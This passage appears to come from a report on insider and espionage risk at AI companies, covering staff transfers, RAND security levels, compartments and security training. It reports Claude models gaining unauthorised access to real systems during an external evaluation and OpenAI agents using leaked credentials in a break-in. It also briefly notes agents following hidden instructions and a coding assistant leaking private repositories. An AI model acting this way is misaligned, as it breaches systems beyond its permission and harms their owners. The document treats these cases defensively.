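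Anthropic began moving its engineers before the July incident. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start to early April, and Fortune (2026) also gives April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfer alongside pauses that came later, so readers could easily mistake it for part of the same response.

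In that effort, the company put hardening its defences ahead of other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says it acted because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reports that fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and that its computing clusters block outbound traffic by default.

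A transfer made before any public scandal is stronger evidence of commitment than one made afterwards. Exit criteria also strengthen that evidence, because the work ends when it reaches a result rather than on a set date. But Anthropic wrote the criteria, judged whether its teams had met them, and did not list them in its post.

Anthropic says the effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models in an external evaluation environment had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In October, months after most teams had met their criteria, Anthropic had the break-in that Cathedral Systems claimed.

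Much of this work at both companies limits what AI models can access. The same barriers may stop a human intruder, but they do little to stop a researcher from talking too freely at a conference. The transfers and pauses are therefore better evidence of leaders' willingness to make sacrifices for security than of a change in staff habits.

### Whether the commitment lasts

Leaders can put security first more easily in the month after an incident, when customers and officials are watching. By late November 2026, the public record covered only the four months since July. On 2 November OpenAI announced a second "security sprint", in which researchers from Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. Reuters had already asked OpenAI to comment on employees' security concerns, and that request may have affected the timing of the announcement. The second sprint suggests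 that OpenAI is still paying attention to security, but also that some of the work still depends on short bursts of effort.

Stronger evidence came on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The paper also reported that models now need a safety review before each new stage of development and release. Delaying a product costs money, but OpenAI made this decision for the model's safety rather than to protect company secrets, so it is only indirect evidence about the security of weights and insights.

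A year after an incident, an auditor could check how many of the transferred engineers still work on security and who replaced those who left. The auditor could also retest a sample of the old exit criteria and count the accounts that can access model weights, since access tends to expand again as new projects need it. The most convincing evidence would be a launch that the company delayed for security when no incident was in the news.

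Outsiders can see few of these records. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety and security committee in September 2026, argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The companies' own accounts of their transfers and pauses only begin to meet that standard.

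### Speed against security

Some insiders doubt that leaders can keep such commitments. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. In his view, speed matters more to them than security, even against the country's greatest adversaries. Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees who had raised warnings were left with a similar impression of management.

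Even a careful leader has a reason to postpone security measures if they expect rivals to keep going. The measures are certain to delay experiments and annoy researchers right away, while a theft may never happen, and the company may never discover it if it does. Anthropic used related reasoning when it narrowed its pledge in February. According to Shapero, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

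OpenAI rejects the charge. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. OpenAI also says that its new requirements slow the release of models. Anthropic says it has chosen safety over speed in decisions it can make alone, but that slowing the whole industry requires governments and competitors to cooperate.

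DePue's claim is too strong. Both companies gave up some speed in 2026, and Anthropic began before a public incident forced it to. A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's best-documented sacrifices came only after its agents had attacked another company and officials had begun asking questions.

Competition can also be a reason for security, since a company that loses its insights may lose its lead too. Some security measures don't slow research much, so competition is a poor excuse for failing to reach RAND's first two security levels, although it does conflict with security at the higher levels.

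### Whether leaders change how staff behave

Even a lasting commitment from senior managers has to affect employees before it can produce a security culture. The best-known study of that link, *Managing Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies* by Hu, Dinev and colleagues (2012), surveyed employees and used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that tests how well a proposed chain of influences fits the answers.

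Employees who saw top managers taking part in security initiatives tended to view the rules more favourably, feel that others expected them to comply, and feel able to do so. Management participation was also strongly linked to organisational culture. In the model, both affected employees' intention to comply only through these attitudes and beliefs. If that is right, a leader's example works by changing what staff think is normal and feasible, and an order from management will achieve little if staff think they cannot follow it.

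*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) pooled results from 95 empirical papers on why employees comply with security policies. It sorted 401 explanatory variables into 17 categories and estimated how closely each was related to compliance. An earlier version, presented in 2017 and based on 25 studies, found that employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs mattered most, while rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link with compliance. A company should therefore not expect a line about security in everyone's performance review to do much by itself. Pay may work differently for senior leaders, because they control budgets and deadlines, but these studies were not designed to test that.

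This research suggests that employees who see their leaders take security seriously also tend to say that they follow security rules or intend to, but it does not establish that the leaders caused the difference. In a typical survey, the same person describes both the managers and their own behaviour on the same day. A conscientious employee may both follow the rules and notice what managers do about security, and a cheerful employee may rate everything highly. Well-run companies may have both committed leaders and careful staff for another reason, such as better hiring.

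Self-reports are another problem because people often overstate their compliance, particularly if they suspect that their employer will see the answers. People who intend to follow a rule may also break it when they face a deadline. Pooling many studies makes the average more precise, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share.

A company could learn more from its own records. If it plans to have the heads of twenty departments give up their exceptions to security rules, discuss a recent near miss with their teams each month and release staff time for repairs, it could draw lots to decide which ten begin now and which ten begin six months later. It could then compare how quickly the two groups fix known weaknesses and remove access that nobody needs. With twenty departments, the company could detect only a fairly large effect, but the comparison would be based on what people did,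 and drawing lots would prevent the leaders' enthusiasm from determining who went first.

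## Matching staff rules to the sensitivity of the work

It is better to set security rules for each group of staff according to what its members can access. Even committed leaders cannot impose the strictest rules on everyone without burdening hundreds of people who hold no important secrets. If a company sets mild rules for everyone, one careless or dishonest researcher can expose its best work.

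### From a list of secrets to a set of rules

A company starts by listing what is sensitive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest considering six properties of each algorithmic insight. Four affect how hard the insight is to protect: its size and complexity, who needs it for their work, where it exists (in code, on slides, in someone's memory) and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. The other two, how easily it transfers to other models and how long it will stay valuable, affect how much an attacker would want it.

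Suppose the list includes a training trick that takes three sentences to explain, leaves no trace in the finished model and should stay useful for two years, along with a new product feature that any competitor can study on launch day. The trick needs strict protection because anyone who hears it can remember it and use it elsewhere, while the feature needs protection only until the launch. Failed experiments also belong on the list, since a rival who learns what does not work can skip it. Executives' calendars and travel plans belong there too, because the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room allegedly looked them up.

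For each entry, the company chooses which of RAND's five classes of attacker it intends to stop. That choice suggests a level of protection, from ISL1 to ISL5, but leaders still have to decide whether it is worth the cost. If they decide it isn't, the executive responsible for security should write down which attackers the company has decided not to stop.

The company bases each group's rules on what its members can access, whatever their job titles. An IT administrator or an executive's assistant may have access to more than a senior researcher. One insight can exist in several forms, and a thief needs only one, so the rules have to cover everyone who can access it in any form. For this reason, RAND does not assign rules to particular kinds of insight.

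### RAND's ladder of staff rules

RAND's benchmark for each level combines technical, physical and staff measures. The table lists the main staff measures, except those on devices and remote work. Each level includes all the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Staff rules added at this level | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements | Make clear to staff that research techniques are secret |
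| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing; structured offboarding; security training; protected ways to report concerns | Reduce what one stolen account or one departing employee can expose |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with named members; screening of new hires; monitoring for unusual behaviour on company systems; random spot checks | Stop or catch an insider |
| ISL4 | Approval for international travel; disclosure of relationships; compulsory holidays and job rotation; exit screening; review of publications and social media posts | Make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit, pressure or plant someone |
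| ISL5 | Government-cleared staff, or an equivalent check; one top-level compartment per person; tighter travel limits; possibly housing on site | Confine even a top-priority state operation to one compartment |

At ISL2, need-to-know sharing relies on managers, and anyone who wants to share a result more widely has to explain why. At ISL3, the company writes these boundaries down. Each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, a list of named members and its own confidentiality agreement. The login system enforces the member list.

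In structured offboarding, the company promptly cuts off a leaver's physical and digital access, recovers devices, confirms that the leaver has returned or deleted company data, and reminds them of their continuing duties. The confirmation is the weakest of these steps if it rests on the leaver's word, so the company should also check its logs. Google closed its first inquiry into Linwei Ding after he signed a similar assurance.

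Screening new hires for warning signs in their backgrounds works poorly against a capable state, which can train its own people for years before they apply and give them excellent records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that planted employees are hard to detect and rely mainly on compartments to limit what each one can take.

Behaviour monitoring begins with a record of what is normal for each account. The software raises an alert when, for example, an engineer opens a compartment for the first time or downloads ten times as much as usual. Most alerts will concern innocent people. Suppose a company of 1,000 employs one thief, and each month its software has a 90 percent chance of flagging the thief but also flags 2 percent of everyone else. The security team will receive about 20 alerts a month about honest employees and at most one about the thief. The team should check the records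 discreetly before anyone makes an accusation.

At ISL4, monitoring becomes much more intrusive. A designated team combines building-entry logs with information about trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of staff communications. In the simpler spot checks, which start at ISL3, security staff visit people at random to see how they handle sensitive material. These checks catch things that software misses, such as a notebook left open on a desk.

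Disclosing relationships mainly protects against blackmail and seduction. RAND describes one kind of extortion in which an adversary persuades an employee to do something slightly improper that seems unimportant. The adversary then says it was a serious offence and threatens to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating. The threat loses most of its force if the employee can tell the company early and keep their job. Employees will soon stop disclosing mistakes if the company dismisses everyone who does.

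During compulsory holidays and job rotation, a colleague takes over someone's work and may notice records that do not add up. But the colleague needs the same access, so more people can reach material that the company wants to restrict to a few. Exit screening from secure areas can include searches of bags and clothing for drives, printouts and photographs, but it cannot stop researchers from leaving with information they remember.

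At ISL5, only people cleared under a single country's system, such as cleared US persons, can access certain insights, and the benchmark rules out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. No one may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. RAND considers that rule particularly difficult for AI companies because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Staff might also have to live at or beside the facility, which would reduce their unsupervised contact with outsiders.

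### Which measures need years of preparation

A company can introduce the first two levels quickly. ISL3 is within the range of what defence contractors and other regulated firms already do, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that may need it within several years to begin preparing its screening, monitoring and offboarding. At ISL4, the insider-risk programme, travel policy and exit-screening procedures all have long lead times.

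ISL5 measures take the longest to put in place. Isolated buildings of the required standard can take years to construct and accredit. Building up a supply of cleared staff and reorganising research so that nobody has to cross between top compartments both take sustained investment. A company may also need the government's help with clearances, and it cannot control how long that takes. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national programme to prepare the personnel checks, facilities and technology in advance, so that the United States could use them if it decided they were necessary.

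Another RAND report, on how governments might strengthen security at AI companies, warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. A company with 40 employees may have only one person who understands a given system, so it cannot rotate that person out of the role.

### How compartments work from day to day

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting insights and illustrate it with an invented company. Its training team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power than rivals use. Dr Chen, who is on another team and helps decide which training data to prioritise, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

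With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, she asks her manager, who contacts the head of the training team. The head of the team sends back a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. At ISL3, an authorised researcher writes the summary so that it reveals none of the recipe's techniques, then sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything.

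ISL4 adds a second approver and a hidden marker that identifies Chen's copy if it leaks. At ISL5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office. Two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff transfer it on a removable storage device under a two-person rule.

Chen gets an answer at every level, but she misses the conversation in which a colleague who understood her problem might have mentioned a related result that she had no reason to ask for. ISL2 already removes the worst exposure and takes only a few messages, so it is worthwhile for almost any AI company. The higher levels take more of her time and protect against more determined thieves.

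### Compartments at OpenAI

OpenAI has been moving from open sharing towards compartmentalizing information for several years. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. According to the November 2026 Reuters report on NDTV, he shared the memo with some board members after a hacker got into the company's Slack. OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-storage service GitHub, and most of its code in one widely accessible repository.

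By 2025 OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes projects that only people formally "read in" could open or discuss, with limits on what even senior staff could share with each other. OpenAI also used fingerprint scans and developed sensitive projects, including its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, in isolated, offline environments. City AM writes that OpenAI tightened the restrictions after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, while OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach.

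The codename and the formal list of members resemble ISL3, and the fingerprint scans and offline systems resemble ISL4. But adopting a few of a level's measures does not give a company that level's protection, because a thief can use any route that remains open. Outside researchers say they reached the shared repository through employees' accounts in July 2026, about a year after the reports of tenting. OpenAI seems to have strongly protected selected projects while much of its other code stayed open to many staff.

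OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work, and points to its separate, more tightly controlled repositories. Reuters' sources had concerns about the company's practices, but one of them confirmed the restriction. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also uses AI models to search its systems for weaknesses, including excessive permissions. This is useful because permissions accumulate as people change teams. To judge how well these measures work, an auditor would need to know how many people can open each restricted repository and how many of them did so in the past month.

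AI assistants can accidentally expose compartmented information. An assistant with access to all of a company's code may reproduce a restricted technique for an engineer who isn't allowed to open the original file. RAND lists this as a separate way to lose insights, and describes a 2025 demonstration in which researchers got GitHub's coding assistant to leak source code and passwords from private repositories. A company can reduce the risk by giving an assistant only the permissions of the person using it.

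### Why staff work around costly rules

A rule protects nothing if staff avoid it. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits for themselves as well as for their employer. The paper compares their willingness to comply to a financial budget that managers can overspend. Each rule uses up some of that willingness, and when little remains, people begin to choose which rules to follow.

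*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this research, lists things that use up the budget, including physical and mental effort, delays, failed attempts and having to restart a task after an interruption. The load builds up over a day's tasks, and how burdensome a rule feels matters more than its measured burden. Over time staff may stop taking a company laptop with them, avoid working with outside partners or leave the organisation.

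How much a new rule burdens staff therefore depends on the rules they already follow. Before a company requires approval for sharing between teams, it could save staff some effort by abolishing an old rule that no longer protects much, such as a password change every 90 days for people who now log in with hardware keys. Security teams seldom get credit for removing rules, so a senior manager may have to ask them which ones could go.

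Employees who stop following a security rule may still care about security. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), an analysis of 118 interviews at a multinational organisation, found that some employees who felt unable to follow the official policy devised their own protections, a practice the paper calls "shadow security". These protections may be less safe than the employees believe, and the security team usually cannot see them.

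**Example – the summary that never arrives**

Suppose a researcher asks another team for a summary and hears nothing for four days, with an experiment due to start on Friday. She and a friend on that team set up a private chat on their own phones, turn on disappearing messages and agree never to use project names. She thinks she has been careful, but the company now has a secret on two phones it does not control and no record that it was shared. If her manager punishes her, the next pair will hide their chat better, but he may find that one overworked person handles every request if he asks why the summary took four days.

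Kirlappos and colleagues recommend learning from such workarounds because they show what staff need and are willing to do. *Comply or die is dead*, which analyses interviews with 126 employees about why they broke policy, also centres on the conflict between security and productive work. These studies share an author, Angela Sasse, and rely on what people in ordinary organisations told interviewers. They explain well why employees evade rules, but cannot predict how many researchers at an AI company would. Still, a demanding ISL4 rule that half the staff evade could easily protect less than an ISL3 rule that nearly everyone follows.

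### Costs to research, trust and fairness

Compartments slow down research. City AM reported that tenting had frustrated some of OpenAI's teams and slowed collaboration, although it didn't say by how much. A company can reduce these problems by promising to answer requests between teams within one working day, and by opening compartments once their contents have lost their value. RAND notes that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, so every compartment should have a set date for deciding whether it is still needed.

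The loss of unplanned exchanges is harder to repair, because nobody knows which ideas people would have had. Larger compartments help, since a group of 60 can argue freely, but an insider can also steal more from each one. Leaders have to accept either some lost exchanges or some added exposure to theft.

Recruitment may suffer too, since OpenAI and Anthropic have relied partly on their openness to attract staff. This is evidence of what employers think researchers want, but weak evidence of how many would turn down a job at a less open company. According to Reuters' sources, some OpenAI employees have become more worried about openness as AI grows more capable, and such employees might prefer a company that guards their work.

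Monitoring can make honest people feel like suspects. Kirlappos and Sasse argue that most employees are trustworthy and that suggesting otherwise raises the cost of enforcement, encourages non-compliance and makes violations harder for security experts to detect. The last effect is plausible because a thief's violations stand out less when many other employees also break rules.

Despite this argument, a company still has reason to monitor staff, since Google finally got its evidence against Ding from his upload logs. It can lessen the harm by telling staff what it collects and who sees it, monitoring executives too, and keeping the data out of performance reviews. It should be more hesitant about one of RAND's ISL4 measures, planting traceable false versions of sensitive documents, such as a slightly altered training recipe, to identify who leaks them. A researcher who discovers that an experiment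 failed because of a planted error is unlikely to trust the security team again.

Foreign-born staff may face more than their share of suspicion. City AM described rising concerns about xenophobia in high-trust roles, in an industry where much of the technical workforce is of Asian descent. Even a neutrally worded rule can affect people unequally. For example, a travel approval requirement matters far more to an engineer who visits her parents in China every year than to a colleague who holidays in Spain.

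Some of these rules have a real security reason. Extortion can include threats against family members, so an employee with relatives under a hostile government may be easier to pressure. But origin is a very poor guide to who will steal. Ding's hundreds of uploads set him apart from his honest colleagues in a way his nationality could not. The exclusion of foreign nationals at ISL5 is also based on citizenship, so it gives a company no reason to treat a citizen differently because of ancestry.

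To treat people fairly, a company should apply the same conditions to everyone in a compartment and publish its grounds for refusing travel or access. Staff should be able to appeal to someone outside the security team. The company should also compare how often it refuses or investigates people of different nationalities, and look for an explanation if the rates differ. Fair treatment probably also helps security, because an employee who expects suspicion has a reason not to report a strange approach from a foreign recruiter.

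RAND's experts agreed that compartments and personnel security were essential, but they disagreed about how much disruption was worth accepting. They generally accepted that strong security was both necessary and expensive, and disputed whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular company. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most participants with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. Each side may have been judging by the attacks it knew best. The right answer for a company depends on what its secrets are worth and who is likely to want them, so its leaders cannot settle the question by averaging the experts' opinions.

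### A company of 1,000 people

The leaders of a hypothetical AI company with 1,000 employees want to keep its unreleased training methods from criminal groups and dishonest insiders. They also think a foreign state may want the complete recipe for training its next model. They sort staff by what each person can access.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Rules | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General staff: 800 people | Sales, support, finance and most product engineers | ISL2: need-to-know sharing, training, structured offboarding | They know less about the research and sometimes wait for an answer |
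| Research staff: 170 people | Researchers and engineers who work on unreleased methods | ISL3: compartments, screening, behaviour monitoring, spot checks | Slower exchange between teams, and a feeling of being watched |
| Core staff: 30 people | Those who can see the complete recipe, and the administrators who control access to it | ISL3, plus travel approval, disclosure of relationships, compulsory holidays and exit screening | Intrusion into private life, which may make these jobs harder to fill |

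Sorting staff by the sensitivity of their work saves a lot of time. Suppose the rules for core staff take ten minutes of each person's working day. If the company applied them to all 1,000 employees, it would lose about 167 hours a day, the work of roughly 21 people. Limiting them to the 30 core staff reduces the loss to five hours.

Some people end up in unexpected groups. The chief executive is not in the core group, because she needs to know how well the next model performs but not how it is made. The core group includes two junior administrators because they can grant themselves access to everything. An executive assistant is in the research group because the calendars he manages show who is meeting whom about which project.

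The core group's additional rules come from ISL4, but the company has not reached that level because it lacks the isolated networks, separate encryption for each compartment and shielded rooms that ISL4 also requires. A state with a year and a few million dollars might still get the recipe. The leaders record this in writing and begin planning a secure building, which will take longer than introducing any of the staff rules.

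Six months later, the core group has grown from 30 people to 45, mostly because project leads added colleagues who might need access at short notice. The executive responsible for security asks each lead what those colleagues have opened since joining. The eleven who have opened nothing lose their access that afternoon.

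## Designing the training programme

Rules can't cover every decision staff face, even when they match the sensitivity of the work. Training should prepare staff for the decisions that remain, such as how to answer a friendly question about an unpublished result. Some companies have far more experience of this than others. By 2024 Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage programmes for years, while John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that some smaller companies he had advised had not thought about the problem at all.

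### The cycle in NIST's guide

A company with no training programme can follow the cycle that *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024) sets out for US federal agencies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide as Special Publication 800-50r1. Private companies can use it voluntarily, though some codes and laws impose their own training duties. The cycle moves from planning to analysis and design, then to development and delivery, and then to evaluation and improvement. The phases can overlap.

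Planning starts with a goal, which describes what the company wants people to learn. Designers turn it into objectives, which describe what a course will cover, and outcomes, which describe what a learner can do afterwards. For example, an AI company might want to leak fewer research details at conferences. The objective might be to explain which results are public and how to decline a question. The outcome might be that a researcher can sort ten facts about her own project into public and restricted, and can politely decline a question about a restricted one. An instructor can check that outcome in ten minutes, but couldn't do the same for "staff understand the importance of confidentiality".

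In the analysis phase, the training team works out what each role's tasks require and what the people in that role already know, because the course has to close the gap. Merritt and colleagues suggest considering how difficult, important and frequent each task is. A task that is difficult, important and rare, such as cutting off a compromised account during a training run, is worth a practice session because few people will learn it on the job.

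Analysis may also show that training is the wrong remedy. In one of the guide's invented scenarios, a review finds sensitive papers lying on desks although the policy requires them to be kept in locked cabinets, and the training manager orders folders with "Keep It Clean" stickers. The manager should first have asked whether the cabinets were full or too far away. Merritt and colleagues warn against using training to solve a problem that isn't caused by a lack of knowledge or skill.

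A company can buy ready-made training material on passwords and phishing, but it will probably have to write much of its material on espionage. Merritt and colleagues exclude wider programmes against insiders and physical threats from their scope, and a general course is unlikely to teach staff which details of a training method are secret. Merritt and colleagues advise trying new material on learners from each audience before releasing it.

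The sample policies tie training to access. New users must complete the general course within 24 hours of receiving an account or lose access, and people with significant security duties must complete role-based training before using systems that process sensitive information. Anyone who misses a refresher course loses their account unless a senior security official grants a waiver. Busy executives are likely to ask for waivers, so the company should keep a list of who receives them.

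The guide uses the Kirkpatrick Model to evaluate training at four levels: whether people liked the course, whether they learned anything, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets the results it wanted. Merritt and colleagues recommend recording a baseline before the course and asking about behaviour three to six months afterwards. Even then, a change may have another cause. If a company introduces compartment training and a new file-sharing tool in the same month, either could explain a fall in misdirected documents. The team should revise a course as soon as feedback shows that it isn't working.

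### General awareness and role-based training

Awareness activities remind everyone of the basic rules and where to get help, while role-based training teaches particular people the skills that their access requires. Merritt and colleagues divide staff into three overlapping groups: all users, holders of privileged accounts, and people with significant security or privacy responsibilities. An AI company should interpret the second group broadly, because a researcher who administers no systems may still know the company's best training method.

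| Role | Main content | Decisions the person should make differently |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Approaches by strangers, approved channels, screens and whiteboards | Report an odd approach the same day, even when unsure; keep sensitive work off personal messaging apps |
| Researchers with access to insights | Elicitation, compartments, publication review, unfamiliar code | Decide before an event what is off limits; check the member list before discussing a restricted project |
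| Engineers who run training clusters | Privileged accounts, outside software, AI agents | Confirm an urgent access request through a second channel; give each agent its own limited account |
| Executives and their assistants | Impersonation, travel, calendars, meeting rooms | Accept a call-back without complaint; withhold travel plans from anyone who has no need for them |
| Recruiters | Planted candidates, false identities, questions that candidates ask | Describe unreleased projects only in general terms; find a referee's contact details independently |
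| Contractors | The general rules, the limits of their access, whom to call | Refuse access that the contract does not require; never lend or borrow a badge |

Recruiters need their own session because interviews can leak information both to and from candidates. A candidate may apply only to learn what a team is building, or may be a spy a foreign state wants to plant. Recruiters will rarely recognise such people, but they can avoid revealing secrets in interviews and report doubts to the security team. Nationality alone isn't a reason for doubt.

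Assistants often know better than security guards what belongs in a meeting room. Prosecutors say the recorder at OpenAI was inside toilet paper, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026). Gifts and building work deserve attention too. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence didn't find until 1952. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers renovated government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room. Knowing about these cases gives assistants a reason to ask who sent a gift or let the builders in.

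### Situations particular to AI companies

An approach can look like an ordinary opportunity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list fake research collaborations, invented academic institutions, and front companies that offer consulting services or investment. Other approaches begin with a small favour or a romantic relationship. A researcher can't reliably tell a real recruiter from a false one, since both ask about her work and offer money. Even if she is unsure, she should stop and tell the security team when the questions turn to unreleased work, the fee seems far too high for the task, or the other person asks her to hide the contact from her employer. She should do the same if a foreign official proposes a private meeting or brings up her relatives. Many of these contacts will be innocent, so a report should not count against her or the other person.

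For conferences and parties, the simplest rule is that staff may discuss only what the company has published. The rule needs examples, because researchers can reveal a result by confirming a guess, admitting that an idea failed or correcting somebody's deliberate mistake. Elicitation also happens online, in technical forums and group chats. A prepared reply helps, such as "I can't discuss unreleased work, but our paper covers the general approach". Draft slides and paper submissions may also contain sensitive insights, so someone should review them before the author sends them out.

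RAND's third level, ISL3, adds training for everyone who joins a compartment, with refreshers later. The training covers codewords, what may cross the compartment's boundary and how to report a suspected violation. Mistakes are easiest to make in conversation. If a colleague mentions a codeword over lunch, a member should check the authorised list before answering, because knowing the word doesn't prove membership. The link between a codeword and its subject is also secret, and a calendar entry that reads "Project Heron: cheaper training" reveals it.

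Researchers also have to be careful with unfamiliar code repositories. Flaws in the software that manages code can let an attacker run a program on a researcher's machine as soon as she copies a repository. In late December 2022, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, and stole sensitive data from infected systems. Staff should open unknown code only in a separate environment that holds no company secrets. The company has to make that environment quick to start, or researchers will keep using their ordinary machines.

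An internal AI assistant may show an employee material from a compartment she doesn't belong to. The course should teach her to stop and report it, without copying the answer or asking more questions to see what else appears. It should also explain that the assistant's answer does not authorise her to use the material, and that the fault lies in the assistant's permissions, not with her.

Software can now imitate a familiar voice or face, so recognising the chief executive on a video call no longer proves who is calling. If a caller asks for access, money, a login code or unusual secrecy, staff should end the call and ring back on the number in the company directory. Executives need to practise this too, because if the real chief executive reacts angrily to being checked even once, an assistant could stop checking.

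AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, create a newer problem when they hold passwords or access keys. An engineer who would never lend a contractor her login may let an agent work under it. She should instead give the agent its own account, with an expiry date and only the access the task needs, so the logs show which of them did what. An agent may also follow instructions hidden in a web page or file. If the agent looks for other credentials or tries to reach systems unrelated to its task, she should cut off its access before investigating. OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials in the Hugging Face break-in.

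### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly teach

OpenAI already trains staff to recognise approaches from spies, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in October 2026. The report relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the sessions. In one training scenario, a stranger who is really a spy regularly appears with a child at a San Francisco playground, makes small talk with an OpenAI employee and asks about work. Leaders have also warned staff that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them.

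The sessions include practical instructions. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case an adversary has compromised kitchen or cleaning staff. It repeats this advice often, sometimes on Slack. Some sessions also tell the story of a US diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a woman with champagne to his hotel room, then a second woman when he declined, and then a young man.

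These specific instructions are OpenAI's. The reporters write only that employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, which could mean a full course or a single email, and they quote no statement from either company. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company has a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk and related fields, but that does not show what the team teaches.

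The instructions to wipe whiteboards and hide the company logo are sensible and take little effort to follow. Wiping a whiteboard keeps its contents from anyone who later enters the room, so staff don't have to guess which cleaners are trustworthy. Hiding the logo makes employees harder to pick out in a café, although many of them probably name their employer online.

The stories are memorable, but they may teach staff to watch for charming strangers and overlook colleagues. Both Ding and the man accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room were employees. Mint also cites Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee sentenced to 42 months after a jury found him guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he was paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private information about the kingdom's critics. OpenAI's scenarios would cover such cases better if some involved a colleague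 who wants to borrow a badge or asks for data that his job doesn't require.

### Which formats can teach the mindset

Merritt and colleagues describe ten ways of delivering training and recommend mixing them, but don't rank them for teaching a security mindset. The best available clue to how well each format would teach it is what trainees have to do.

An annual online course mostly teaches rules. A company can use it to tell a thousand people how to report a lost phone, and can record that they finished it. In another of the guide's invented scenarios, finance staff take a one-hour course every year, yet an audit finds that they aren't properly protecting colleagues' bank details. Short modules also teach rules, but a company can send one out within days of a new scam.

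Discussing a real incident can teach more if the leader stops before the ending. A group could hear only what Google's investigator knew by the end of his first call to Ding, and each person could then say what they would check next. Proposing a check is closer to real work than hearing the answer, which seems obvious afterwards.

Exercises show whether people can follow a procedure under pressure. An instructor might phone an assistant in the voice of the finance chief, ask for tomorrow's travel plans and see whether the assistant calls back to verify the request. For simulated phishing, Merritt and colleagues advise involving lawyers in the design, telling staff that exercises take place and never singling out those who fail. The same precautions make sense for phone exercises. An exercise prepares people mainly for the attack it imitates, so by itself it builds what Yudkowsky calls ordinary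 paranoia.

Threat modelling inside research teams seems most likely to teach a security mindset. A team identifies who might attack its project, how, and which assumptions its security depends on. The members have to find the answers themselves, and they know the project better than any trainer does.

**Example – the training-run dashboard**

In a 90-minute session, a research team writes down that "only we can see the dashboard for our training run". Using the exercise from MIRI's dialogue, the members replace this with the checkable claim that "the dashboard accepts logins from 14 named people". An engineer looks and finds 61 accounts, including one for an AI agent that writes weekly summaries and answers questions from any employee. The team removes 46 accounts and limits the agent to answering questions from team members.

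This ranking is a judgement, and threat modelling can become form-filling if a team gets the same template every quarter. But a good session may lead the team to fix a weakness even if nobody's thinking changes. That is a reason to spend researchers' time on threat modelling before there is better evidence about training.

### A first-year schedule

The NIST guide does not specify training hours for each role, so the schedule below is a proposal for an AI company starting from very little. "Core" means the general rules. Everyone takes two 15-minute modules every half-year.

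| Role | Before access | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General staff | 1 hour: core | 1.5 hours: modules, incident discussion | 0.5 hours: modules | 3 hours |
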